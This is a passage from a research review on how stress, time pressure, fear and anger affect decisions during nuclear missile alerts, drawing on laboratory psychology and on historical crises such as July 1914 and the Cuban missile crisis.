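The way students searched was related to whether they answered correctly, but this does not prove that poor search caused the errors. A very anxious student might both search badly and reason badly about what they had seen. Klein and Baradell (1993), in *Relationship of life stress and body consciousness to hypervigilant decision making*, gave the same task to 61 students and examined the existing stress in their lives. (Kitty Klein is not the Gary Klein of the recognition model.) The more anxious students did worse, which fits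 Keinan's result but leaves the same doubt about cause.

Incomplete search also does more harm on analogy questions than on many real tasks. Students cannot safely skip any answer, because any one they have not read might be correct. An experienced radar operator may know that certain readings hardly ever change the conclusion, and can skip them with little risk of error.

### Does moderate stress improve search?

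Janis and Mann expected people who still hope for a good solution to search most thoroughly under moderate stress. They expected poor search when stress is very low, because nothing seems to be at stake, and when it is very high. This is the inverted-U curve again, applied to search instead of performance.

Tait tested the idea on business executives. She sent questionnaires to about 950 manufacturing companies in Michigan, and 263 of those that replied had recently opened or expanded a plant or were planning to. The executives rated how stressful the decision had been and described how they had gone about it. She measured their thoroughness in four ways.

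| Measure of thoroughness | How it varied with stress |
|---|---|
| Number of alternatives considered | Highest at moderate stress, but the pattern was weak and could be chance |
| Re-examining the alternatives | Rose steadily with stress |
| Estimating risks and costs | Rose steadily with stress |
| Number of features researched, such as wages or taxes | No clear relationship |

Only the first measure shows any sign of the predicted curve, and Tait concluded that there was "very limited support" for the model. She also checked whether more thorough executives made better decisions. Executives who researched more features judged the differences between states more accurately, as measured against published figures, but those who considered more alternatives did not. None of the four measures was associated with greater satisfaction afterwards.

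This is weak evidence about emergencies. Some executives were recalling decisions from five years earlier, and choosing where to build a factory rarely causes extreme fear. Tait notes that her "high" stress may have been only moderate compared with the stress of escaping from a burning building. If so, she studied stress levels at which Janis and Mann would expect little harm.

Research on a real danger did not produce much better evidence. In 1982 Perry, Lindell and Green published interviews with 230 people living at three distances from Mount St Helens, conducted while the volcano was threatening to erupt. They expected those nearest the volcano to perceive more risk and be more vigilant. But people at all three distances perceived similar risk, so the researchers could not compare vigilance at different levels of perceived risk. They still counted the result as support for the theory,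 because everyone seemed worried and was looking for information. Tait rightly rejects that conclusion, since the same finding would have fitted several other theories.

High stakes can also encourage careful thought. Tait describes experiments by McAllister, Mitchell and Beach in which people reading business cases chose more analytical methods when the decision was important, hard to reverse and one for which the decision-maker would be held accountable. When the researchers held the participants themselves accountable, instead of a character in the case, only accountability had a clear effect. The decision to launch nuclear weapons has all three features to an extreme degree. A president would have strong reasons to think carefully, but might lack the time or composure.

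### When the "hypervigilant" group did better

Johnston, Driskell and Salas (1997) offer the most direct challenge to Janis and Mann. They trained 90 US Navy enlisted personnel to identify contacts, such as ships and aircraft, in a simulated radar task. One group learned to search thoroughly and in order. The other learned a quicker, selective search that the researchers called hypervigilant.

The hypervigilant group scored 14.60 on average and the vigilant group 7.85. High stress lowered scores from 12.14 to 10.11, or about 17%. The difference between the two ways of searching was more than three times as large as the effect of stress.

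The score multiplied accuracy by the number of contacts a person handled, so it heavily rewarded speed. One operator could score higher than another while making more mistakes.

| Operator | Contacts handled | Share identified correctly | Score | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 9 | 87% | 7.8 | About 1 |
| Selective | 20 | 73% | 14.6 | More than 5 |

Speed probably explains much of the real difference too. The hypervigilant group's score was 1.86 times as high. If both groups had handled equally many contacts, the vigilant group could have identified at most 54% of them correctly (1 divided by 1.86), even if the hypervigilant group had made no errors. Unless the vigilant group's accuracy was that low, the hypervigilant group must have handled more contacts.

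For a ship in crowded waters, a combined score is a reasonable measure, because an operator who lingers over one aircraft may never get to the next. A warning crew could face a similar task if it had to sort out dozens of missile tracks in a regional war. But in a nuclear alert, the single judgement of whether the country is under attack matters most, and an officer who gets it wrong cannot make up for it by handling other contacts quickly. In the imaginary example, the selective operator is about twice as likely as the thorough one to be wrong about any given contact (27% against 13%).

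Thorough operators lose their advantage if the deadline passes before they finish. Selective search then works better even for a single judgement, provided the operator checks the right information. Likewise, in Payne and colleagues' simulation, the most thorough rule did worst under a severe time limit.

Johnston and her colleagues also did not test panic. Their hypervigilant group had learned which information they could safely leave out, and they applied this method calmly. Janis and Mann describe hypervigilant people as leaving things out because fear drives them from one option to the next. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that incomplete search can work well, but almost no reason to think that people can decide well in a panic.

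The 2025 review *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* describes the quick, memory-based choices of firefighters, pilots and other experts as an efficient way to adapt to a short deadline. This argument holds only for people with relevant experience.

Without that experience, a short deadline usually seems to make decisions worse. Tait cites Rolf Bronner's simulation of company decisions, in which time pressure led executives and students to gather less information and their groups to perform worse. She also describes an experiment by Christensen-Szalanski in which business students had either five or 45 minutes to analyse cases. Those with five minutes were more likely to say they would have preferred a different, more complex method, and they were less confident in their answers. If warning officers also noticed that they would have preferred a more complex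 search, they could report less confidence, which would help a commander more than a firm statement based on incomplete evidence.

### The trouble with inferring stress from behaviour

If a historian infers that a leader was under extreme stress because the leader jumped between options during a crisis and chose in haste, and then uses that stress to explain the haste, the argument is circular. To avoid this, the historian needs evidence of the leader's stress other than the leader's choices.

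In *Understanding the Impact of Emotional Stress on Crisis Decision Making*, Sawatzky (2022) criticises Janis and Mann's model for tracing a leader's stress to the act of deliberating, so that the same evidence is used to infer both the stress and the behaviour it should explain. George describes a related problem in research on international crises, where investigators can seldom measure each leader's stress directly and so cannot easily tell moderate stress from acute stress.

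To avoid this circular reasoning, Sawatzky used the complexity of leaders' thinking as a separate sign of the conditions in which they made decisions. Psychologists can measure this complexity by scoring a speech or memo for how many viewpoints it recognises and how well it connects them. He applied the measure to American leaders in two early Cold War crises and then revised the model.

This is an improvement, because a researcher can score a leader's words without knowing what the leader went on to choose. Some circularity remains, because simple language is a sign of simple thinking, which is part of what the model says stress produces. A leader may also speak simply because they are in a hurry or addressing the public. The method also needs enough text to score, and a president who spoke for two minutes on a conference call would leave very little.

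Janis and Mann also used physical measurements of stress. In 1969, they and a colleague asked students to choose between a nasty taste and a loud noise. The students' hearts beat fastest as they announced their choice and slowed after they learned they would be spared both. Janis and Mann took this as evidence that having to decide is stressful, but Tait notes that the prospect of the taste or the noise could explain it just as well.

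Two similar experiments recorded participants' pulses continuously. Their stress kept rising for a while after they chose, then fell before anyone told them they were safe. A person who decides quickly in order to feel better may therefore not feel relief right away, though choosing between unpleasant tastes is very different from making a decision about nuclear war.

Tait raises the deeper objection that the full model may be impossible to test. The four poor ways of coping look nearly alike when judged by Janis and Mann's seven standards. An observer may be unable to tell hypervigilance, which is supposed to come from panic, from defensive avoidance, which is supposed to come from lost hope. Researchers could not ethically frighten people enough to produce the extremes, and people who have deceived themselves about a decision cannot describe it reliably. The model is more useful for listing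 the ways a decision can go wrong than for predicting which one will happen.

### Applying the model to an alert

Nobody has tested the model in a nuclear alert, so any prediction from it is inference. The four questions suggest that officers and leaders would be in different positions. An officer has grounds for hope because more data should arrive soon, when the radars either detect missiles or fail to. The officer also knows from procedure how much time there is. Hope and a known time limit should both make an orderly search more likely.

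A president who believes the warning could see serious risks both in launching and in waiting. The model then predicts avoidance if no option seems tolerable, and hypervigilance if a tolerable option seems possible but time is running out. Which response it predicts depends partly on what the president believes about the country's forces. A president confident that submarines could retaliate days later would have a tolerable option.

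A hypervigilant president would probably seize a ready-made option, because the military aide's book is full of them. George expects organisations to apply prepared plans mechanically when they have little time to adapt them, even though a real crisis usually differs from the one planned for. He adds that secrecy makes this more likely, since fewer outsiders have questioned the plans. Nuclear strike plans are among the most secret. The model does not predict which option the president would take, because ordering a strike would end the stress of deciding, but refusing to believe the warning might too.

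A president cannot formally delegate the decision, but could still privately shift the burden by doing whatever the head of Strategic Command seemed to favour. An officer could do the same with a checklist or a machine's assessment. An AI system that reported a 96% probability of attack would let a frightened officer feel that the judgement had already been made. Automation bias can arise from simple trust in a machine, but here the officer would defer because it was a relief.

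The worry about checklists has some indirect support. *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures* points out that firefighters may depart from their standard procedures when a situation is unprecedented and lives are at risk. Those situations are also the most likely to cause acute stress, which may push people back towards the rules. The argument relies partly on laboratory findings that stress makes people fall back on habit, and later researchers have had trouble replicating those findings.

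Officers can follow a procedure without avoiding a decision. A rule that requires both satellite and radar evidence, for example, protects a frightened crew from acting too hastily. Officers would be avoiding a decision if they noticed that a step did not fit the situation and followed it anyway because it was on the checklist.

Bolstering would be harder to spot because it can look like growing conviction. A president who had begun to lean towards launching might treat each new report as confirmation and dismiss the empty radar screens on the grounds that the missiles were not yet in range. That would be reasonable only until the missiles should have appeared on radar, and a president who had stopped weighing the evidence might not notice when that time had passed.

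A president who delays a decision to wait for radar evidence may be acting soundly. Harmful procrastination is more likely in the years before an alert. Every option in a nuclear attack is dreadful and the danger usually seems remote, so a leader has a motive and an excuse to avoid thinking about it. George notes that leaders who put off a decision in this way also neglect to gather information and make realistic plans. But a president who skips briefings and exercises may just be busy, so poor preparation alone would not be evidence of avoidance.

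## How have leaders decided under stress in past international crises?

Political scientists cannot test presidents under stress in a laboratory, so since the 1960s they have used leaders' telegrams, minutes and memoirs from many dangerous crises to study whether leaders decide worse under stress. Nearly all of this work concerns leaders and their advisers, so it offers little evidence about warning officers.

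### Finding stress in the archives

Researchers usually infer a leader's stress from the situation the leader faced. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, the political scientist Charles Hermann defined a crisis as a situation that threatens a government's most important goals, leaves little time to respond and takes its leaders by surprise. Whether a situation meets this definition depends on how the leaders themselves saw it. Hermann proposed to establish this from interviews if possible, and otherwise from public statements, memoirs and the reports of colleagues and journalists.

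He expected leaders in a crisis to decide in a small group at the top and to bypass normal procedures. They would have too little information, so they would rely on loose historical analogies or on what they already believed about the other side, which would make them more likely to overreact or underreact.

Hermann expected officials to respond almost by reflex when a threat is grave and urgent but anticipated, because they have a plan ready and little time to change it. One of his examples is the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948. The American general Lucius Clay had proposed an airlift by early April, and when Soviet forces began to stop traffic on 24 June, he called for one to start the next day.

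A missile alert has features of both Hermann's crisis and his reflex, because it would come as a surprise but planners have prepared for it for decades. It may be closer to a reflex for warning officers, who practise constantly, and closer to a crisis for a president who has rarely rehearsed. Studies of surprised leaders could therefore miss the danger that people will carry out a prepared plan without asking whether it fits the situation.

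### July 1914 and October 1962

The best-known historical evidence that stress harms decisions comes from the weeks before the First World War. In *The 1914 Case*, Holsti (1965) analysed published collections of diplomatic documents from Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. Coders looked for statements about time pressure and about the choices open to each country, its allies and its enemies. Holsti compared the month up to 28 July with the final week, from 29 July to 4 August.

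According to Holsti's later summary of the findings, quoted by George, leaders sent far more messages as stress rose, worried more about time and thought less about long-term consequences. They often disregarded information that did not match their expectations. They also came to believe that they and their allies had few choices left, while their enemies were still free to prevent a war. Kaiser Wilhelm wrote that he would have to mobilise because the Tsar was doing so, and that the Tsar "takes the responsibility upon himself".

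Holsti found much the same pattern in documents meant only for a government's inner circle as in the whole collection, which suggests that leaders were not writing such things for effect.

A more serious difficulty is that some of these leaders had few choices. Russia's generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria alone. When the Kaiser tried at the last minute to attack only in the east, his chief of staff, Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise an army of a million men. Holsti accepts that rigid plans helped create the belief that only one course was open. Seeing few options is therefore not necessarily a sign of poor thinking, because the military may have prepared only a few.

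The time pressure of 1914, by contrast, was partly imaginary. No country could cripple another with one quick blow, but in the last week before the war leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could and intended to. In a missile alert, the deadline would be real if the attack were. But a president who overestimated what the country would lose by waiting could still set a shorter deadline than necessary.

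Holsti later compared 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which began when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. American intelligence specialists thought the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days. According to George's history, *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, one of President Kennedy's first decisions was to use the time available and not be hurried into action.

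*Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) found that in 1914, British and German newspapers and diplomats exaggerated the language of power when reporting the other side's statements and toned it down when reporting their own, which made the threat seem greater. American and Soviet newspapers in 1962 did not follow this pattern.

These comparisons show that a severe crisis can end without the kind of war that followed in 1914, but they can't establish that clearer thinking is why the 1962 crisis ended peacefully, because the two crises differ in too many other ways. For example, the leaders of 1962 knew that a war could destroy their own countries within hours, which gave them a strong reason to be careful.

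### Scoring how leaders think

A larger body of research uses integrative complexity, the kind of score Sawatzky used to judge how complex leaders' thinking was. Trained scorers rate each passage from 1 to 7. The statements in the table are invented.

| Score | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises one viewpoint | "They understand only force." |
| 3 | Recognises more than one | "They may be planning an attack, or they may fear one from us." |
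| 5 | Begins to connect them | "The more we prepare for their attack, the more they will fear ours." |
| 7 | Explains the connections within a wider scheme | "Each side's defences alarm the other, so we must weigh the safety we gain from being ready against the danger of provoking the attack we fear." |

Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from two crises that ended in war (1914 and 1950) and three that ended peacefully (1911, 1948 and 1962). Leaders' messages were less complex in the crises that ended in war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

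*War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez, 1977) found the same pattern in United Nations speeches about the Middle East. In a sample from twenty years, all but the Soviet speeches became simpler in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973.

*The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld, 1995) used the records of Kennedy's advisers and found that American leaders maintained moderate complexity even at the most dangerous moments. Their scores rose as they recognised the importance of the problem and weighed solutions, then fell as options closed and no settlement appeared. The scores of President Kennedy and his brother Robert did not fall. They alone in the group knew of a secret agreement to withdraw American missiles from Turkey later, which may have reduced their strain or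 given them more to think about.

### Does simple language mean impaired thinking?

Suedfeld and his colleagues have often explained falling complexity as a sign of "disruptive stress", meaning stress so severe or prolonged that it uses up people's capacity to think. Surprise attacks don't fit that explanation easily. *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks* (Suedfeld and Bluck, 1988) examined nine such attacks and found that the attacker's complexity dropped beforehand, while the victim's did not. An attacker has chosen the time and may already have settled on war, so its leaders might speak more simply because they have stopped weighing alternatives, not because stress has left them unable to.

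Leaders may also simplify on purpose, to convince an opponent that they will not give way. If so, their private papers should be more complex than their public statements. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, count two studies that found this difference, including the study of Kennedy's advisers, and three that did not. But complexity has also fallen during periods of social upheaval in the writing of novelists and scientists who had no part in the crisis and no opponent to convince. Both explanations probably hold in some cases.

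A high score for complex thinking also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Neville Chamberlain's thinking at the Munich conference of 1938 was fairly complex and Hitler's was simple, yet Hitler outmanoeuvred him. Suedfeld and colleagues point out that complex thinking takes time and can distract people from what matters most. An officer in an alert needs some complexity to consider both an attack and a fault as possible explanations, but seldom needs to combine many ideas into one overarching view.

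Computers now allow researchers to score far more text. For the 2024 dissertation *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, Morrison scored the integrative complexity of American, British and Russian or Soviet heads of government from the 19th to the 21st century. Lower complexity was associated with greater reliance on violence and more deaths, but it did not significantly predict whether a leader started the violence or succeeded in the crisis.

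Automated scores need checking against human ones. Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, tested a different program from Morrison's, one built to measure a leader's usual style of thinking. Hand scores of statements by Georgia's president followed the rise and fall of tension around the 2008 war with Russia, but the program's scores did not. Morrison's program measures integrative complexity instead, so this result is only a reason for caution about its scores.

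An earlier presentation, *The integrative complexity of the heads of government* (Morrison, 2023), found that leaders showed lower complexity in crises that began with violence but higher complexity when they faced a threat to their country's existence or of grave damage. A missile warning would meet both conditions, so the findings imply opposite effects on a leader's complexity. Leaders with low scores also responded in more extreme ways, but this link was no longer significant after Morrison controlled for violence and the gravity of the threat. The situation may have caused both the simple language and the extreme response.

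### The leaders who coped

The International Crisis Behavior project, directed by the political scientist Michael Brecher, produced more reassuring results. Its researchers wrote detailed case studies of how governments made decisions under crisis stress. The first four books covered Israel in 1967 and 1973, the United States in the Berlin blockade and in three Middle Eastern crises, and the Soviet leadership during the Prague Spring of 1968. George reports that the quality of decision-making in these crises often improved in important respects, or stayed acceptable or high.

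Researchers sometimes disagree about the same events. Stein and Tanter also examined Israel's decisions before the 1967 war and judged their quality mixed. During that crisis, the Israeli army's chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, was temporarily off duty because he could not cope. A government can evidently function even when one of its most important members cannot cope, so studies of the group and of the individual could reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

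Research programmes also define "crisis" differently. Brecher's project and Suedfeld and Tetlock count the Berlin blockade as a crisis, but Hermann does not, because American officials had expected it. If leaders cope better with crises they expect, a programme that includes anticipated crises will find more leaders coping.

### Does careful procedure bring better results?

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, studied how American presidents handled 19 crises between 1945 and 1975 to see whether leaders who decide carefully also get better results. They looked for seven symptoms of defective decision-making, each a failure to meet the standards for vigilant search in the conflict model, which Janis helped create. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict more.

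Careful discussion may not have caused the successes, because an easier crisis might both leave time for such discussion and be simpler to settle. In hindsight, participants and historians may also remember the discussions before a success as wiser than they were.

In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) re-examined the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases, and argued that the team had relied on accounts that new evidence showed to be incomplete. He also questioned the team's conclusions and its criteria for a good process. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

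One mistaken rating would not change the overall pattern much. But if Welch is right about the sources, the other 18 cases are a greater worry, because their records are thinner.

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, later found some support for the link between decision process and outcome. They studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993, coding the decision process themselves from case histories and having 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes, so the same people did not judge both. How the group was organised and how well it handled information were related to the outcome, while features of the situation mattered very little. If so, better procedures might improve outcomes. However, anyone who codes a process from case histories is likely to know the outcome, which could bias the coding, and none of this research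 included a decision to launch nuclear weapons.

### What acute stress does to policymaking

In his 1986 review, George combined the historical studies with laboratory research and listed the main effects of acute stress on policymakers.

| What suffers | What leaders may do |
|---|---|
| Attention | Overlook important facts, goals and options, and fall back on what worked before |
| Flexibility | Think in stereotypes, resist unwelcome information and decide early to end the uncertainty |
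| Perspective | Neglect side effects and long-term consequences |
| Sense of responsibility | Believe that they have little choice and that the opponent could still prevent disaster |

George treated the list as tentative. He warned that most experiments had tested students, often alone and on simpler problems than governments face, whereas leaders have experience and a staff. Much of his historical support came from Holsti's work on 1914, so the list does not independently confirm that work. Later experiments have also cast doubt on some of the effects, such as people falling back on habit under stress.

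The lost sense of responsibility would matter most in the tense days before an alert, because an opponent cannot call back missiles it has already launched. During those days, each side might wait for the other to make the concession that would prevent a launch.

George also collected cases in which stress apparently overwhelmed a leader. Stalin seems to have been depressed for a time after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. India's prime minister Nehru and Egypt's president Nasser were incapacitated after military defeats in 1962 and 1967. In 1984 a former high official told George that two important members of Kennedy's advisory group, whom the official did not name, had become passive and unable to do their jobs during the missile crisis.

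These cases are uneven evidence about stress. The story of the two advisers comes from one anonymous source more than twenty years later, though Robert Kennedy's memoir also says that the pressure was too much for some people. Rabin may have had nicotine poisoning. Nehru and Nasser collapsed after their defeats, so the cause may have been grief or humiliation. George himself thought that few leaders break down, because most have learned to handle pressure on their way to the top.

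He was more concerned about leaders who keep working while stress subtly distorts their judgement. Colleagues noticed the breakdowns and stepped in, but they would have had much more trouble noticing that a composed and articulate president had stopped considering one of the options.

### Why the findings disagree

Moderate stress may help leaders while extreme stress harms them, which would be the simplest way to reconcile the pessimistic studies with the reassuring ones. This is hard to test because historical records rarely show how stressed a leader was. In *Crisis Management*, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) reviewed more than 100 studies for the US defence department and found that nobody had established the point at which stress becomes harmful. Without that point, this explanation can fit any result, as the inverted-U curve can.

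The choice of cases also affects what researchers conclude. Scholars study the crises of 1914 and 1962 because of how they ended, the first in catastrophe and the second without one. No recorded nuclear crisis has ended in nuclear war, so researchers cannot compare decisions that prevented one with decisions that caused one, and some of the good outcomes may have been luck.

The research on time pressure is more consistent. Shapiro and Gilbert concluded that people who feel short of time consider fewer alternatives and are more likely to decide before they need to and to choose wrongly. Their standard of proof was modest, as they accepted a finding if two sound studies supported it and it seemed to apply to real decisions. But this conclusion fits both the diplomats of 1914 and the laboratory experiments with deadlines.

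### Days instead of minutes

This history is hard to apply to a missile alert, mainly because the crises lasted days or weeks. President Truman first met his advisers about the invasion of South Korea on the evening of Sunday 25 June 1950 and committed ground troops early on Friday 30 June. Kennedy held his first meeting on the Cuban missiles on 16 October 1962 and ordered a blockade on 23 October. Truman's decision took more than 500 times as long as a ten-minute window, and Kennedy's about 1,000 times as long. Hermann counted both as decisions made in a short time, and noted that leaders could have even less time after detecting a missile attack.

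Lebow argues in *Nuclear Crisis Management* that a nuclear crisis would cause more acute stress than any earlier crisis, because the weapons are so destructive and leaders would have so little time. He may well be right, but we cannot tell from past crises how much worse leaders would do.

In one small study, *Integrative Complexity and Emotional Positivity during a Terrorist Attack*, Jhangiani and Suedfeld (2005) measured integrative complexity over minutes by scoring what television presenters said live on the morning of 11 September 2001. On the three North American networks with enough material, complexity fell after the second plane hit the World Trade Center, rose with the news that a plane had struck the Pentagon, fell again when the first tower collapsed and rose after the second collapse. The second collapse came an hour and 42 minutes after the first crash.

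The researchers suggest that the Pentagon news made the problem more complicated and led the presenters to think harder about it. They analyzed only five presenters, the data had gaps, and many of the changes could have been due to chance. The presenters also had to keep talking but did not have to decide anything. Still, the results suggest that people's thinking can become simpler within minutes of a shock, and that a president's time to decide might run out before their thinking recovers.

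A longer crisis also gives a group time to make up for members who are struggling. Kennedy's other advisers noticed that two colleagues had stopped functioning and took over their work. On a hurried conference call, the others could easily mistake such an adviser's silence for agreement or a bad connection. In some of the exercises and incidents Blair describes, no other adviser joined the call, which would leave only the head of Strategic Command to notice that the president was not coping.

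## Do anger and fear make leaders take more risks?

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed that fear and anger can have opposite effects on how people judge risk, although stress researchers usually treat the two emotions as parts of one unpleasant state. If Lerner and Keltner are right, an angry president and a frightened one might respond differently to the same missile warning.

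### Certainty and control

Lerner and Keltner's appraisal-tendency framework begins with how people interpret, or appraise, what happens to them. Angry people tend to feel certain about what happened and able to do something about it, while frightened people feel uncertain and unable to control the situation. These feelings can carry over to the next judgement, even on an unrelated subject. For example, a man who has just argued furiously with his landlord might underestimate the danger of overtaking on a bend.

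In Lerner and Keltner's experiments (*Fear, anger, and risk*, 2001), frightened people made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and riskier choices. The pattern appeared both when people already felt these emotions and when the researchers induced them. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to frightened people's, which suggests that unpleasant emotions don't all make people pessimistic.

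After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues studied fear and anger outside the laboratory, in a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 (*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, 2003). At home that November, participants estimated the chance of events such as being injured in an attack within the next 12 months (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, 2003). Fear raised their estimates and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap. Angrier people also supported tougher policies (ScienceNOW, *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk*, 2003).

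The researchers had compared induced fear with induced anger but had no neutral group, so fear alone could have produced the difference. Mandel and Vartanian (2010) raised this problem in *Bush v. Bin Laden* and added a neutral group. They showed 120 Toronto students a frightening, infuriating or neutral film clip, then asked how much of a threat either George W. Bush or Osama bin Laden posed. The clips worked: average anger was 5.4 out of 8 after the infuriating one and 1.1 after the neutral one. But neither emotion changed how threatening the students thought the two men were. With about 40 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

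### Fear holds up better than anger

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the 2001 experiments with 780 Americans online. The theory correctly predicted people's optimism in general and about positive and ambiguous events. Its predictions were wrong for negative events and for choices between risky and safe options. Those failures matter most here, because a missile attack is a very negative event and a leader has to choose how to respond.

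There is more evidence on fear. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 people and found that fear went with more caution, with an average correlation of 0.22. If the frightened and calm groups were the same size, a correlation of 0.22 would make the average frightened person more cautious than about 67 of 100 calm people. The results varied widely, though, and in a few studies frightened people took significantly more risks.

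Studies that produced stronger fear did not find larger effects, so researchers cannot scale up the effect of a frightening film clip to predict the effect of a nuclear attack. Wake and colleagues also had only five results on choices between losses, the only kind a president would face. Those five averaged almost zero (−0.05), compared with 0.23 for choices between gains, although with so few results the difference could be chance.

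Their data also count slightly against the idea that anger encourages risk. If it did, frightened people should differ more from angry people than from calm ones. The average difference was smaller with angry people (0.13) than with calm ones (0.25), though this too could be chance. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023) combined 114 results from 26 articles and likewise found that fear made people slightly more cautious with money, while anger had no effect on average.

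Anger may affect men and women differently. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking* (Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments with 248 people, mostly young adults. Participants wrote about something that had made them angry, or about their evening routine, and watched a matching film clip. They then pumped up balloons on a computer for five cents a pump, but lost the money from any balloon that burst before they stopped. Each balloon would burst at a random point between the first pump and the 64th, but the participants did not know this.

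A player who stops after *k* pumps keeps the money with probability (64 − *k*)/64, so the average winnings in cents are

5*k*(64 − *k*)/64.

Average earnings are highest at 32 pumps, at 80 cents. Anyone who stops earlier could earn more on average by taking more risk. The table shows how far anger increased risk-taking, in standard deviations. The last column shows how many of 100 calm people would take less risk than the average angry person if scores followed a bell curve.

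| Group | Effect of anger | Plausible range | Calm people exceeded, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.17 | −0.31 to +0.65 | 57 |
| Men | +0.54 | +0.13 to +0.94 | 71 |
| Women | −0.21 | −0.93 to +0.52 | 42 |

Anger had a clear effect on risk-taking only in men. Every US president so far has been a man, but the men in these experiments were mostly in their twenties. The difference between the sexes is also uncertain, because it did not appear in the first and largest experiment. The angry men earned more than the calm ones because the game rewarded boldness, so their risk-taking is not evidence of bad judgement.

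### Anger about the threat itself

Nearly all these experimenters induced *incidental* emotion, which is unrelated to the decision. A president's anger in an alert would be *integral*, because it would be directed at the country that seemed to be attacking. *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions* (Ferrer and Ellis, 2021) compared the two in eight experiments with 5,336 people. Incidental anger lowered people's estimates of risk, as Lerner and Keltner would expect, but integral anger raised them. Where both kinds of emotion had effects in the same direction, the effect of integral emotion was larger.

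This undermines the simplest prediction for an alert, that an angry president would underestimate the danger. A president angry with the apparent attacker might see more danger from that country, and so find the warning more believable. Consistent with this, Mandel and Vartanian found that the more negative students felt about Bush or bin Laden, the more threatening they judged him, although they may have disliked him because they saw him as a threat.

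The effect of anger and fear may also depend on whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from another person, as it does when leaders must guess an enemy's next move. *Emotion, Decision, and Risk* (Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez, 2012) compared bets on random gambles with bets on what other people would do. Angry people took more risks than frightened people on the gambles. But Wake and colleagues count it among the few studies in which fear was associated with greater risk-taking, and note that the outcome of one of its tasks depended on another person's cooperation.

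### Officers, citizens and dominant leaders

Military officers apparently expect to feel angry in response to an attack. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* (Post, Slovic and McDermott, 2026) describes a survey about an imagined attack meant to force the United States to accept an adversary's demands. In the military sample, 89% said they would feel high levels of anger and 29% high levels of fear, so some expected both. They were predicting their reactions to a hypothetical scenario, though, and officers may find it easier to admit to anger than to fear.

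Ordinary people seem to react in a similar way to real violence. *Terrified or Enraged* (2023) found in two studies that anger was the main response to terrorism, and that making people angry after they saw news of terrorism increased their support for retaliation. A member of the public risks very little by supporting retaliation, but a president would expect the other side to fire back.

Post and colleagues conclude that angry leaders would consider riskier responses. They base this partly on the older finding that anger encourages risk-taking, which has held up less well than the finding about fear. The link between anger and wanting to punish someone supports their conclusion better, because a person can want revenge without misjudging the risk.

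Political scientists have also begun to measure physical signs of emotion in bargaining experiments. Renshon, Lee and Tingley (2017), in *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems*, measured skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. A commitment problem arises when a rival is growing stronger and cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, which gives the other side a reason to fight now. A leader who expects to lose missiles within minutes has a similar reason to use them. Skin conductance measures arousal but cannot distinguish anger from fear, so on its own it cannot test whether the two have opposite effects on risk-taking.

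Some leaders may be freer than others to act on their emotions. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, part of a Texas National Security Review roundtable, McDermott (2026) worries most about personalist leaders, who dominate their governments and face few institutional checks. These leaders choose advisers for loyalty, so they hear little disagreement, and their rise to power has taught them to trust their instincts. McDermott also cites simulated war games in which overconfident players, especially men, were more likely to attack.

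Her argument is plausible, but nobody can compare how personalist and more constrained leaders respond to a nuclear attack. The difference between them may also shrink when leaders have only minutes to decide. Legislatures, courts and voters can restrain an American president over months, but they take no part in the conference call.

### When deaths become statistics

Along with anger and fear, a lack of feeling is at issue. Slovic, a psychologist who has long studied how people respond to mass suffering, argues that people feel too little about very large numbers of deaths, which he calls psychic numbing. One person's death can be vivid and painful, but the difference between one million deaths and two million is hard to feel.

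If a person's distress grew with the square root of the number of deaths, two million deaths would feel only about 4.5 times as bad as 100,000, despite being 20 times as many. Post and colleagues make the same point by imagining that a president had to kill a random civilian in the situation room to obtain the launch codes. That would feel far more terrible than ordering a strike that killed millions, although the civilian would be no more innocent than the strike's victims. No one has measured this numbing in a leader deciding whether to launch.

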